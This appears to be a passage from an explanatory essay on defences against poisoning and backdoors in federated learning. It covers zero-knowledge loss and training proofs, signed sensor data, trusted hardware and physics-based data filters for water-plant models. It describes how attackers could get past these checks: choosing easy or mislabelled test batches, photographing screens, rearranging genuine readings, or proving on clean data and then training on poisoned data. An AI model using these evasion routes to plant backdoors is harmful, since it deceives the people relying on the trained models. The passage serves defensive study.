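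*ZK-HybridFL* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026) describes a proof that does cover the model's calculations. The system has no central server, and participants publish their models on a shared ledger. Each participant commits to its model and to a private batch of examples it didn't train on, then proves the model's loss on that batch. Others build on the models with the lowest proven losses. Since the models are public, this isn't a substitute for secure aggregation.

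Taherpour and Wang prefer private test data because a fixed public dataset covers too few situations, and participants would gradually tailor their models to it. But their proof can't show that a private batch is representative or correctly labelled. An attacker could test its model on easy examples, or on barred sevens labelled as ones, in which case a successful backdoor would lower the proven loss. Taherpour and Wang write that the proof requirement lets only correctly trained updates influence the ledger, but a proof about a batch the participant chose can't establish that.

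The server could choose the test data instead. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a system for auditing language models in which the developer commits to the model before the auditor reveals the test texts, so the developer can't tailor the model to them. They call this a proof of training, but it leaves out the training steps because they think proving those would take too much computation for language models.

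Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These estimates are for a single text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) and come from adding up benchmarks of the main operations on artificial data. Committing to one of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds. A developer does this once per published model, but a federated client that trains all the parameters has a new model to commit to every round.

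Even with test data from the server, a low average loss is weak evidence against a backdoor. Suppose the backdoor affects one input in 10,000 and raises the loss on that input from 0.1 to 8. The average loss rises by only 7.9/10,000, or about 0.0008. This kind of proof is better at catching updates that make the model worse on ordinary inputs, provided the server has suitable data.

### Where did the data come from?

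A training proof would be much more valuable if attackers couldn't invent their data. One way to restrict them is to have sensors sign their readings. For example, a camera could sign every picture it takes with a built-in secret key. The client would then prove, without revealing the pictures, that each training example has a valid signature.

The server would have to trust the manufacturer to certify only genuine cameras and to keep the keys safe from the cameras' owners. Even then, the signature doesn't show what was in front of the lens. An attacker could photograph a screen, and a keyboard's user can type the poisoned sentence. The signature also doesn't cover labels that people add later, so a genuine picture of a barred seven keeps its valid signature when somebody labels it as a one.

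Trusted hardware, a protected area of a processor, can run a program and sign a statement identifying it. A client could train there and skip the zero-knowledge proof, which would save a great deal of computation. But the server would then have to trust the chip's maker and trust the chip to resist tampering by its owner. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* that such hardware certifies a computation but not the data that went into it.

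Their own system checks the data against physical laws. In their scenario, water plants jointly train a model that detects attacks on pumps and tanks. A malicious plant includes readings from an attack in its training data as if they were normal, so that the model learns to ignore that attack. But a plant's readings must be consistent with one another. A tank's level must rise or fall according to the flow in and out, and water should flow when a pump is running. The system derives such rules from attack-free records, with tolerances for noise, and accepts a client's training data only if at most 1% of the rows break a rule.

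To prove this without revealing the readings, the client commits to 1,024 rows and the server picks 32 at random. The client then proves that at most one of the 32 breaks a rule, which takes 12 seconds on an Apple M3 Pro. Sampling makes the test looser than the 1% rule, because a client with 5% of its rows breaking a rule still passes about 52% of the time. The unadjusted attacks in the benchmark broke the rules in more than 20% of rows, and sampling caught them 99.8% of the time.

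Nijsse and colleagues tested the protection from the full 1% rule on ten clients, three of them malicious, using data from a small water-treatment plant built for research. The attackers knew the rules and adjusted their readings to satisfy them. Without the filter or these adjustments, poisoning lowered the detection rate for the targeted attacks by 11.7 percentage points under plain averaging, in the runs where it had a measurable effect. The filter removed about 78% of the damage across five ways of combining updates (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). Some of that reduction came from the adjustments, which weakened the poison. Of the 60 adjusted batches, 38 still passed the filter.

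The filter rejected no honest client, but each client's data was a slice of the same plant's records, so this doesn't show how it would treat a plant with different equipment. The filter also depends on what a plant measures. At a second test facility, which didn't meter consumers' demand, the rules covered only 3 of 14 recorded attacks. Data from a good simulation of the plant could satisfy every rule, and so could genuine readings rearranged in a misleading order. Signed and dated readings would help against both.

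A more basic weakness is that nothing proves the update was computed from the committed readings. A client can prove that its honest data obey the rules and then train on poisoned data. Nijsse and colleagues suggest preventing this with a training proof or by repeating the training in randomly chosen rounds. Repeating the training would require clients to reveal their data for those rounds.

A training proof would add the most in this kind of system. Each client goes through 4,734 rows twice per round in batches of 128, which takes about 74 steps, and its network is far smaller than the one in zkDL's benchmark. At less than a second per step, the proof would take little more than a minute on a suitable graphics processor. It would also block reversed and multiplied updates, which the physical rules can't detect because the clients' data are genuine. The attacker could then only use poisoned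 data that obey the plant's physics.
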